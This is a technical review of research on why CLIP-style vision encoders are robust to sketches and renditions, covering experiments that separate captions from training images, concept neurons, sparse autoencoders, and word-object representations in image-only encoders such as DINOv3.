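CompoSET's low scores are therefore a problem for anyone who relies on a dual encoder to tell such scenes apart, but they are evidence of a weak signal, not a reversed one. The signal could be weak because the image vector hardly represents which object is red, or because cosine similarity with a caption picks up little of what the image vector represents.

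## Whether robustness comes from captions or from training data

In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP lost far less accuracy than label-trained encoders on sketches, artworks and objects in unusual poses. OpenAI compared its best CLIP encoder, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

| Test pictures (accuracy in %) | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
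|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| New photographs collected in the same way (ImageNetV2) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Objects at odd angles and in odd places (ObjectNet) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because that test includes only photographs that a similar label-trained network had misclassified. The other rows don't have this problem, and CLIP still leads by 35 points on sketches and 51 on renditions.

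OpenAI's *CLIP*, the announcement of the encoder, offers a "cheating" hypothesis that networks trained on a benchmark pick up patterns that hold only in that benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam papers. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so it couldn't do this. The captions or the variety of the 400 million training images could also explain its robustness. CLIP differed from the ResNet in all three respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

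### Effective robustness

A network that gets better at recognising photographs usually gets better at recognising sketches too, so raw accuracy on sketches is a poor measure of robustness. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for this. For a model f it is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

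where β is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained networks. It gives the accuracy on changed images that one would expect from a network's accuracy on ordinary ones.

In the table, CLIP and a label-trained network both have an ordinary accuracy of 76.2%, but CLIP scores 60.2% on sketches and the label-trained network scores 25.2%. If we use this one network to approximate the curve, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is 60.2 − 25.2 = 35.0 points. If CLIP had the same sketch score but an ordinary accuracy of 90%, β would be higher and its effective robustness lower.

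Training on a random half of the same dataset lowers both accuracies, but it moves a network along its trend line and not away from it. A larger collection of the same kind of image therefore raises accuracy without raising effective robustness. This makes the sheer number of CLIP's images an unlikely cause, and leaves their variety, the captions and the way people use the encoder. (All of these tests concern changes in how the object or the photograph looks, and not other weaknesses, such as written words that override an object.)

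### Captions and labels on the same images

The most direct test of the captions comes from Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To get images with both category labels and natural captions, they took ImageNet photographs, many of which came from Flickr, and recovered the title, description and tags that each photographer had written there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of ImageNet's training set. The text is often indirect (one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night"), but it includes the name of the image's category for 94% of the images.

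They trained a CLIP model on the images and this text, and trained the same image encoder on the images and labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same trend line for most of the changed test sets, and neither came close to the released CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy, and replacing the Flickr text with "A photo of a …" and the category name raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, but neither change increased effective robustness.

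On its own, this experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The caption-trained model scored only 2.7% on sketches, so there was little room for a difference to show. The images also came from ImageNet, which has hardly any drawings, so the experiment wouldn't reveal it if captions help an encoder connect drawings with photographs of the same thing.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used more varied images and removed most of the language. They started with a SimCLR encoder trained only on the images in YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images, 11% of the total, by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, and trained the encoder further on those labels. They compared this encoder with a CLIP model trained on all the images and their full captions.

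| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average on changed images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The model trained on captions and the model trained on labels taken from those captions had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet. This is good evidence that an encoder doesn't need sentences to become robust. It doesn't show that an encoder can become robust without words, because the labels came from the captions. A drawing and a photograph whose captions both mention a violin would get the same label, so the labels could connect the two images in the same way as captions would.

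Fang and colleagues also ruled out two minor possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet without text, using SimCLR's successor and two related methods, brought little or no effective robustness. In over a hundred trials with different zero-shot wordings, some wordings seemed to make CLIP more robust, but only by making it less accurate. Mixing in random guesses could produce the same effect.

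This reveals a flaw in effective robustness as a measure. If the ResNet-101 from the first table guessed at random on half of the images, its accuracy would fall to about 38.1% on ordinary photographs and 12.6% on sketches. The caption-trained model above, which lies on roughly the same trend as label-trained ones, scored 31.5% and 2.7%. The half-guessing network would sit well above that trend and seem robust, though it has learned nothing new. Comparisons of effective robustness are safest between models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, such as the two in the YFCC experiment.

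Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training images, and that captions help only indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without paying people to label them. Their evidence is strong for the comparison between captions and labels, but weaker for the comparison between captions and images alone, because every classifier in the study had some access to category names.

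*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence that the source of the data matters. It compared CLIP models trained on six public collections, including YFCC, LAION and Conceptual Captions, and found that how robust each collection made the models varied substantially with the way the test images were changed. The collections differ in their captions as well as their images, so the result can't be attributed specifically to the images.

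### Whether CLIP had already seen sketches

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, it might have learned something general from their variety, or it might simply have trained on many sketches.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) first tested a narrow version of the second explanation, that CLIP had trained on near-copies of the test images. It used LAION-400M, a public web collection used to reproduce CLIP. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with nothing much like them in the collection to as much as 69% on those with a near-copy.

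They then removed the advantage, starting from a version of LAION without duplicates, to which they had added ImageNet's own images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left CLIP's training data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

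Deleting the near-copies lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, while its ordinary ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 68%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would score roughly 14% on sketches. The near-copies therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's effective robustness, and about 31 points remain.

But deleting the closest matches to particular test images leaves many other drawings in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that a dataset pruned this way in the earlier study still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. This time they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, along with thousands from the test sets, and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions.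 They used strict thresholds and discarded doubtful cases, which left 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions.

They trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of images, each totaling 57 million, and tested them on the usual test sets after removing misfiled images.

| Training images | Natural photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
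| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs didn't fall. The second row is a control. The strict filter had also discarded collages, images of text and other hard-to-classify pictures, and their removal might have caused the drop. Adding only renditions restored the accuracy, so the lack of renditions was the cause. The drop in accuracy was about the same at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, although nobody has shown that this holds for billions.

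The model trained only on photographs matched the others in effective robustness on new and unusual photographs, but lost most of this advantage on sketches and renditions. Models trained on more photographs still needed fewer training renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so some ability did carry over.

The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. The 2023 study left open whether sketches of cats and photographs of dogs could teach an encoder to recognise a sketch of a dog. Its pruned CLIP did well on sketches when other renditions remained in the training data, while the later study's CLIP did badly when nearly all renditions had been removed. Together, these results suggest that drawings of some things help an encoder recognise drawings of others. They don't prove it, because the 2023 study's pruned set could still have contained less similar drawings of the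 same objects.

All of these models trained on captions, so the result counts against the idea that captions alone make a representation depend less on appearance. An encoder can train on many photographs captioned "dog" and still do poorly on drawings of dogs. Captions may still help when the training data includes drawings, because drawings and photographs of dogs then share a word, which an image-only encoder doesn't have to connect them. None of these experiments tested whether captions help in this way.

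They also show that a mild test reveals little about how well a model handles sketches. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images and measured robustness with two collections of new photographs. One of them, CIFAR-10.1, is a newer test set for CIFAR-10's ten everyday categories.

| Linear probe accuracy (%) | CLIP, matched | DINO, matched |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
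| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, CLIP lost 12.8 points and DINO lost 12.9. On the smaller dataset, CLIP lost 7.9 points and DINO lost 6.1. Captions added no robustness in these tests. But both new test sets consist of photographs, and the model trained without renditions also did as well as the others on photographs. CLIP and DINO could therefore still differ greatly on sketches, in either direction, despite their similar losses on ImageNetV2.

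Liu and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the scale of the training data determines robustness. The matched pair can't test the effect of scale, because both encoders trained on the same amount of data. The released CLIP trained on far more images than the matched CLIP and scored higher on ImageNetV2. But the released DINO also beat its matched counterpart, by 65.5% to 53.5%, after training on about an eighth as many images.

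### The case for detailed captions

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that captions contribute to robustness as well as the training images. They prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that captions can help a model separate an object from its usual background.

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and in training nearly all cows stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand. Let $z_a$ measure how cow-like the animal looks. It averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 1 because animals vary a lot. Let $z_b$ measure the background, with values very close to 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the test, animals and backgrounds are unrelated.

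A label-trained model relies mainly on the background, which separates the two classes more cleanly in training. Xue and colleagues reuse an earlier proof that the model's test accuracy is at most two thirds, and at most one third when the background doesn't match the animal.

A contrastive loss also has to separate one cow from another, because each cow picture must match its own caption. Differences between cows therefore become useful, provided the captions mention them. Xue and colleagues show that the model then compares an image with the description of a cow using approximately the score

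$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_a+(2p-1)\,z_b$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the animal's appearance and p is the share of training pictures with the usual background. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, this is $2z_a+z_b$. For a cow on sand the score is $2z_a-1$, so the model is right whenever $z_a$ is above 0.5, which happens 69% of the time. For a cow on grass it is right 93% of the time. The average is 81%, and no model could do better than 85%.

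The σ² in the score comes from captions that describe how individual cows look. If the captions only said "cow", the score would become $z_a+z_b$, and the model would be right about a cow on sand half the time, no better than guessing. Describing variations in the grass wouldn't help.

A second mechanism works across categories. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a label-trained model can't separate trees from greenness. But some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background, and captions that mention them teach the model that a tree needn't be green. How much this helps depends heavily on the number of categories. In one of the paper's examples, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the real one, and label training reaches at most 60% accuracy. With the same values, the theorems for captions give perfect accuracy only if there are about 3,600 categories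 or more. With fewer, accuracy is at most 50%, even if every caption mentions everything.

The proofs use linear encoders and a simplified loss, so Xue and colleagues also ran experiments on COCO and Conceptual Captions. To save computation, they mostly trained a small network on top of frozen encoders already trained on other data. Models trained with CLIP's loss had higher effective robustness than label-trained ones, and replacing the captions with bare labels reduced that effective robustness. But the CLIP-style models also had lower ordinary accuracy, and the two kinds had similar accuracy on the changed images. These results are modest support for the theory, because the half-guessing network also looks robust when models of unequal accuracy are compared.

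The theory is largely consistent with Fang and colleagues' findings. A title like "A Phone Call at Night" doesn't describe what the phone looks like, so the theory would predict little benefit from it. For the same reason, the theory probably doesn't explain the released CLIP's robustness, since that model also learned from ordinary web text. The theory also concerns misleading backgrounds, not sketches that were missing from training. It is more plausible that unusually detailed captions could add a kind of robustness that ordinary ones don't.

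More recently, Gowda and colleagues tested two methods that don't use captions of individual images. Explicit guidance, shown in the table below, adds a loss based on category descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image vectors through a frozen part of a language model before they reach the classifier.

| Accuracy (%) | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ordinary photographs | 58.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
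| ImageNet-R, renditions | 10.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Waterbirds on water (usual background) | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Waterbirds on land (unusual background) | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Women with blonde hair (common in training) | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Women without blonde hair (rare in training) | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

The first two rows come from one model, and the other rows from models trained to classify birds and faces. Accuracy on renditions rose, but so did ordinary accuracy. Gowda and colleagues don't report how much of the gain on renditions would be expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear whether effective robustness improved at all. In the bird results, accuracy on waterbirds rose about as much on their usual background as on the wrong one, which suggests that the classifier improved generally rather than learning to ignore the background.

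The results on faces are more encouraging. The task was to classify gender, and in the training images nearly all the women were blonde and nearly all the men weren't. Accuracy on women without blonde hair rose by 20 and 26 points. Part of the contrast with blonde women arises because accuracy on them was already near 100%, but gains this large suggest the models relied less on hair colour. For implicit guidance, the gain could also come from the optimiser, which was different from the one used for the other models. The study shows that language can make a label-trained model more accurate on some misleading images, but not that image captions made CLIP robust.

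### A robust encoder or a robust way of using it

CLIP's original robustness results came from zero-shot use, in which the text encoder supplies the classifier, so they don't isolate the image encoder's contribution. OpenAI tested that contribution by fitting a linear probe to ImageNet's training images and labels.

| Change from zero-shot to fitted classifier | Points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
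| ImageNetV2 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

OpenAI found that the fitted classifier gained as much accuracy on ImageNet as the field had gained in about three years, but on average did no better than zero-shot CLIP across seven changed test sets. Because expected accuracy on changed images rises with ordinary accuracy, most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, although the encoder had not changed. A classifier fitted to only 16 images per category matched zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was still less robust.

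A likely reason is that a fitted classifier uses anything in the vectors that helps separate ImageNet's categories, including textures and backgrounds that are absent from a sketch. A sentence such as "a photo of a banana" is not tuned to those details. The gain on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, fits this explanation.

However, accuracy on sketches fell only from 60.2% to 57.4%, still more than double the ResNet's 25.2%, so the vectors clearly retained information useful for classifying sketches. The classifier's improvement on photographs just did not carry over elsewhere.

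The YFCC experiment suggests that a model can be robust even with a classifier trained on labels. Its SimCLR model had such a classifier, trained on labelled images from Flickr rather than ImageNet, and was about as robust as zero-shot CLIP. This is evidence against the inference Xue and colleagues draw from results like those above, that zero-shot use is crucial and any classifier trained on labels would lose the benefit. The problem may instead lie in fitting the classifier to a narrow set of photographs.

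Fine-tuning the encoder itself can change what its vectors contain. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. A developer who adapts a robust CLIP encoder to one kind of image therefore can't assume that it will stay robust.

This distinction also affects the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues. They used linear probes, so their figures describe a frozen encoder with a fitted classifier. Zero-shot CLIP might have done better or worse on the same images.

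### An experiment that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would train three encoders on the same images, with the same architecture and image alterations: one with captions, one with category names taken from those captions, and one with no text. It would be run twice, once on natural photographs only and once on a mixture with a known share of renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' datasets would suit both runs, and each of their CLIP models took only several days to train on a single machine with four or eight processors. Adding an encoder trained on detailed captions of the same images would test the theory of Xue and colleagues. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, 2023) introduced four smaller datasets with images, labels and captions that would allow a smaller pilot.

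The researchers would then need to run the same tests on the encoders with fitted classifiers and in zero-shot use. For the fitted classifiers, they would freeze each encoder and fit one classifier to photographs and another to a mixture of photographs and drawings. For zero-shot use, they could train a new text encoder to match each frozen image encoder, including the ones trained only on images. Every zero-shot classifier would then come from captions, even though only some of the image encoders had been trained with them. Training each encoder on several amounts of data would let the researchers compare encoders at equal ordinary accuracy.

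If robustness depends only on the training images, the three kinds of encoder should be equally robust on sketches when trained on the same images. If words help by connecting drawings with photographs, the encoders trained with captions or category names should outperform the image-only one when trained on the mixture, but not when trained on photographs alone. An advantage for full captions over category names would be the first clear sign that sentences matter. Under the theory, it should appear mainly for objects on unusual backgrounds and for captions that describe the objects in detail. An easy first step would be to test the two Web-SSL series, which already share their two billion training images, on sketches, fitting the same kind of classifier to each.

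## Whether concept neurons depend on captions

An encoder that recognises a thing in both photographs and drawings has to start treating the two alike somewhere between the pixels and its output. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found single units in CLIP that respond to the same thing in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. A unit, or artificial neuron, is one number in one layer of the network, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image. The researchers called these units multimodal neurons, though many people now call them concept neurons. They seem to support the first view, because a spider and the word "spider" look nothing alike, and captions are an obvious way to learn that they belong together.

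### The Spider-Man unit

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied a CLIP encoder built like a ResNet-50 but about four times as large. The best-known neuron in the paper is unit 244 in the second-to-last layer, which responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider".

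They found it by ranking a large collection of images by how strongly each one activated a given unit, then looking at the top images. This is quick, but it can't show which of the things in those images the unit responds to. So they also synthesised images, using a program that changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Goh developed a version that steers the result towards a face, a logo, a building or a piece of text, so a unit with several triggers yields a separate picture for each.

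Both methods show only what activates a unit most. A unit might respond to something else at medium strength, and the team did find units that behaved differently at medium and strong activations. To check a few units, such as those for world regions and for Donald Trump, they labelled more than 1,500 images by hand and worked out what kinds of image went with each level of activation. They also measured how units responded to pictures of dictionary words.

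OpenAI reported that most of the units were easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions, animals, famous people or styles of art, and one responded to signs of digital editing. But the researchers themselves judged which units were easy to interpret, and people can usually find something in common among a row of pictures.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares CLIP's Spider-Man unit, unit 244, with a unit from Inception v1, an older network trained on labels. The Inception unit responds to photographs of human faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because Inception's training data, ImageNet, contains hardly any drawings and CLIP's web images contain many. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other renditions from the training data, CLIP did poorly on renditions even though it still had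 captions. The Spider-Man unit's response to drawings therefore probably depends on the training images, but its response to the written word is harder to explain that way.

### Cells in the human brain

The researchers took the comparison with brains from a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded single cells through electrodes in people's brains. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her disguised as Catwoman, to sketches of her, and to her written name. Later recordings found cells that also respond to a spoken name. Cells like these, called concept cells, are rare. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, about 15% of recorded cells respond to pictures and about 5% are concept cells, according to Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*.

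CLIP's units seem to respond to themes broader than one person. Another famous brain cell responds to Jennifer Aniston. Goh and colleagues found no CLIP unit specifically for her, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her. Unit 244 responds to ordinary spiders as well as to Spider-Man.

Choksi and colleagues tested whether the resemblance goes beyond a few examples. Using brain scans of five people looking at 50 pictures, they checked whether pictures that produced similar brain activity also had similar vectors in a range of networks. As a group, networks trained on images together with text or sound matched the hippocampus better than networks trained only on images or only on text. Two of the multimodal networks were trained on COCO, which is much smaller than ImageNet, so more training data is unlikely to fully explain the better match.

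This is still weak evidence about captions. The difference between CLIP and a label-trained ResNet was not significant on its own. The signal from the hippocampus as a whole was not consistent across people, so the researchers kept only the 30 most active points in each scan. A scan also averages over many cells, so it can't show whether any of them behave like the Spider-Man unit.

### When a written word outweighs the object

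If one unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name can affect the later layers much as showing the object does. OpenAI found that this can let words in a picture outweigh what the picture shows. One CLIP unit responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting was often enough to cause such errors.

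This is a side effect of giving weight to writing, which helps an encoder match images to captions that repeat it. The text encoder isn't the only cause, because Goh and colleagues confirmed the effect with linear probes as well as in zero-shot use. The task is also part of the problem, since a photograph of a dog with a word written across it contains both the dog and the word, and a classifier has to choose one.

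Gjølbye and colleagues report that Wang and Ma (2025) found that the meaning of words laid over an image did not affect DINOv2's predictions. This fits the idea that captions cause the effect. But DINOv2 can barely read, as the tests below show, so we can infer little from this result about an image-only encoder that can.

### Concepts without a unit, and units with several concepts

A name like "the Spider-Man unit" suggests that each concept has a unit and each unit a concept. Neither is generally true.

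OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco unit, and the concept didn't seem to break down into units for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction across many units. Some units combined things that don't belong together. One responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, repeating an offensive error that earlier photo-tagging software had made.

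Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined units more systematically in a vision transformer version of CLIP. In such a network, each unit adds a fixed vector to a patch's vector, multiplied by the unit's activation. Later attention layers then carry part of that addition over to the image vector. By adding up all these routes, the researchers calculated how much each unit contributes to the final image vector. For unit n and image I, the contribution is approximately

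$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a direction that is the same for every image, $x_n(I)$ is how strongly the unit contributes to this image, and $b_n$ is its average contribution.

CLIP maps images and captions into the same space, so the researchers could describe each direction $r_n$ as a sum of the vectors of a few words. For one unit, the top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which is a fairly coherent set. For another unit, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". With longer descriptions, the second unit's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

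Each unit's contribution mattered for fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers replaced it with its average on all the other images, accuracy barely changed. But they did this for all the units in a layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show what removing any single unit would do.

Removing units is a poor way to find out what they do, because several units often represent the same thing and later layers can compensate for a loss. When the researchers set all the units of one layer to their average activations, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed only those units' calculated contributions to the image vector, so that later layers could not compensate, accuracy was 29.6%. A unit may therefore matter in the intact network even if removing it has little effect.

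The researchers also tested whether the mixed meanings affect CLIP's answers. They looked for words that shared units with a wrong category, and had an image generator make pictures that combined the things those words name with an object from the right category. Of 100 such pictures of dogs, CLIP mistook about 23 for deer, compared with fewer than one when the researchers chose the units at random. For four other pairs of categories, CLIP made this kind of mistake on between 5 and 8 pictures in 100. So the mixing affects CLIP's answers, but usually not by much.

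### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions and not in single units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the version that Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained on CLIP, it turns a vector v into features φ(v) and then tries to rebuild v from them:

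$$\phi(v)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts the two matrices W to minimize the squared difference between v and $\hat v$. For the smallest of the three CLIP encoders, a vector of 768 numbers became 24,576 features, with about 30 active per patch.

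The autoencoder can separate concepts that a single unit mixes. As an invented example, suppose a layer has two units, and that ships produce the activations (0.8, 0.6), cars (0.8, −0.6) and birds (−1, 0). The first unit can't distinguish ships from cars, because it has the same value for both. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these three directions as its features. For a picture of a car, the dot product of the activations with each direction is 0.28 for ship, 1 for car and −0.8 for bird. Keeping only the largest value sets the other two to 0, and the car direction alone rebuilds (0.8, −0.6) exactly.

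The training needs no labels, so people have to look at a feature's top images to decide what it stands for. A feature that looks like "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur. Ro and colleagues therefore measured how much of the image a feature depends on. They cropped each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, so that most patches appeared in both crops with the same pixels. Local features stayed active at the same spots, while global features often moved.

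They then removed one group or the other from the patch vectors and trained new linear probes on what was left.

| Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 | CLIP-L/14, larger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 74.8 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Global features removed | 75.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Local features removed | 64.9 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

Removing local features lowered CLIP-B/16's score for labelling the regions of an image from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing global features made almost no difference. For classification, removing either group improved accuracy in the last column, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that features are separate components and that the encoder needs each of them. Because the researchers trained a new probe after each removal, the results show what a classifier can still read from the vectors, not which features CLIP itself relies on.

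According to Ro and colleagues, most earlier work with sparse autoencoders on vision encoders focused on which concepts the features represent. Lim and colleagues (2024) removed features to see how classification changed, and Pach and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for how closely a feature corresponds to one concept. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders jointly on several vision models to find features the models share. Their method seems the most promising for studying the effect of captions, because it could show whether an image-only encoder has the same joint features for words and objects as CLIP. The studies of CLIP alone show that its units have mixed meanings, but they don't show whether training on captions caused this.

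### Written words in encoders that never had captions

Units selective for objects can form without training on captions. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found object detectors in a network trained to label scenes, and Dravid and colleagues (2023) found units shared by different vision models. These findings don't explain how an encoder learns to connect an object with its written name. That involves three abilities that people often treat as one: reading the letters, knowing what the word means, and representing the word and the object in the same way.

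In October 2026, Gjølbye and colleagues tested all three on the same encoders, using the change that a printed word causes in the image vector. To test reading, they checked whether the ten words with the most similar effects included the word's plural or base form ("roads" for "road", "appear" for "disappear"). To test meaning, they used the countries-and-capitals test.

For the third ability, they compared words with photographs. To find the direction in which tigers differ from other things, for example, they averaged the vectors of about 50 tiger photographs and subtracted the average over all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then ranked all 1,000 categories by the cosine similarity of their directions to the effect of the printed word "tiger", to check whether the word and the photographs pointed in a similar direction. They did this for 200 object names, without training anything to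 translate between words and photographs.

| Correct match among the ten nearest (%) | Plural or base form | Capital | Photographs of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B (captions) | 98.7 | 55.0 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP2-B (captions) | 100.0 | 18.3 | 63.0 |
| DINOv3-7B (images only) | 85.3 | 60.0 | 32.5 |
| DINOv3-H (images only) | 81.3 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| DINOv3-L (images only) | 73.3 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
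| DINOv3-B (images only) | 33.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Web-DINO-1B (images only) | 29.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| DINOv2-G (images only) | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Untrained network | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Encoders can learn to read without captions. The three largest DINOv3 encoders read well, which agrees with the Web-SSL results on charts and documents. But captions make reading much easier to learn, since CLIP-B and SigLIP2-B read almost perfectly and are the same size as DINOv3-B. An encoder that reads well can still lack the other abilities. SigLIP2-B, for example, found every plural and base form but fewer than a fifth of the capitals.

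Some knowledge of word meaning doesn't need captions either. Besides capitals, the two largest DINOv3 encoders grouped brands by industry and nouns by category about as well as CLIP-B. They were worse at synonyms, mainly those of abstract words. Gjølbye and colleagues chose 75 concrete words and 75 abstract ones. DINOv3-H found the synonym for 14 of the concrete words and 3 of the abstract ones, DINOv3-7B for 17 and 5, and CLIP-B for 15 and 17. The counts are small, but they are consistent with image-only encoders learning a word's meaning from what appears near it in pictures, while captions can also teach words for things that no picture shows directly.

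(None of these encoders understands words nearly as well as a language model does. In about nine out of ten comparisons, both DINOv3-H and CLIP-B placed a word closer to one that differed by a single letter, such as "torch" and "touch", than to its synonym.)

The third column is the most surprising. For more than half of the 200 names, DINOv3-H ranked the right category first out of 1,000. The average cosine similarity between the effect of a name and the direction of its object was 0.234, almost the same as CLIP-B's 0.237. It stayed at 0.230 when the researchers used only photographs without detectable text, so the similarity can't simply come from the word "tiger" appearing in photographs of tigers. An encoder can therefore learn to represent a word and an object in partly the same way without training on captions.

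Even in a caption-trained encoder, a written word changes the image vector mostly in a different way than the object it names does. The cosine similarity between the two effects is 0.24, so only about 6% of the word's effect, measured by squared length, is in the object's direction. This holds for both CLIP-B and DINOv3-H.

### How an image-only encoder could learn names

A plausible explanation is that DINO is trained to match different views of the same image. If one crop of a photograph contains the word "honey" on a jar and another contains the honey, the encoder can match the crops better if its representations of the word and the honey have something in common. Gjølbye and colleagues leave open whether the encoders learned mostly from objects near the words or from other words in the same picture.

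Much of DINOv3's training data came from public Instagram posts, and people often write on the pictures they post there. Text that describes the photograph it's written on serves as a caption, even though the encoder receives it only as pixels. The results show that an encoder can form concept neurons without a separate text input or a loss that matches images to text, but not that it could form them without written labels in the images.

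Size alone isn't enough for an encoder to connect words to objects, since Web-DINO-1B and DINOv2-G both have at least a billion parameters and neither did. But DINOv3-H was trained to imitate DINOv3-7B, so its own size isn't a good guide to the scale behind it. The 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO would be a fairer comparison, particularly since it had become quite good at reading charts, but Gjølbye and colleagues tested only Web-DINO-1B. They also can't explain why DINOv3-H connects words to objects about twice as often as the encoder it learned from.

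### Adding captions afterwards

Gjølbye and colleagues then further trained ten of the image-only encoders to match COCO photographs with their captions. They used a CLIP-style loss and a frozen text encoder, and excluded every photograph with detectable writing in it, which left about 461,000 captions. In DINOv3-H, the share of words with a synonym among their ten nearest neighbors rose from about 2% to 11%. The other nine encoders changed little.

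The starting score is so low partly because this test printed each word on only 4 backgrounds instead of 96, which makes the measurement noisier. Even so, the score after training on captions was higher than the original encoder's score with all 96. Training on spoken captions, which contain no letters, raised the score to 8%, so the gain doesn't come from learning about spelling. The encoder got slightly worse at finding capitals, but that change was smaller than the variation between fonts and positions.

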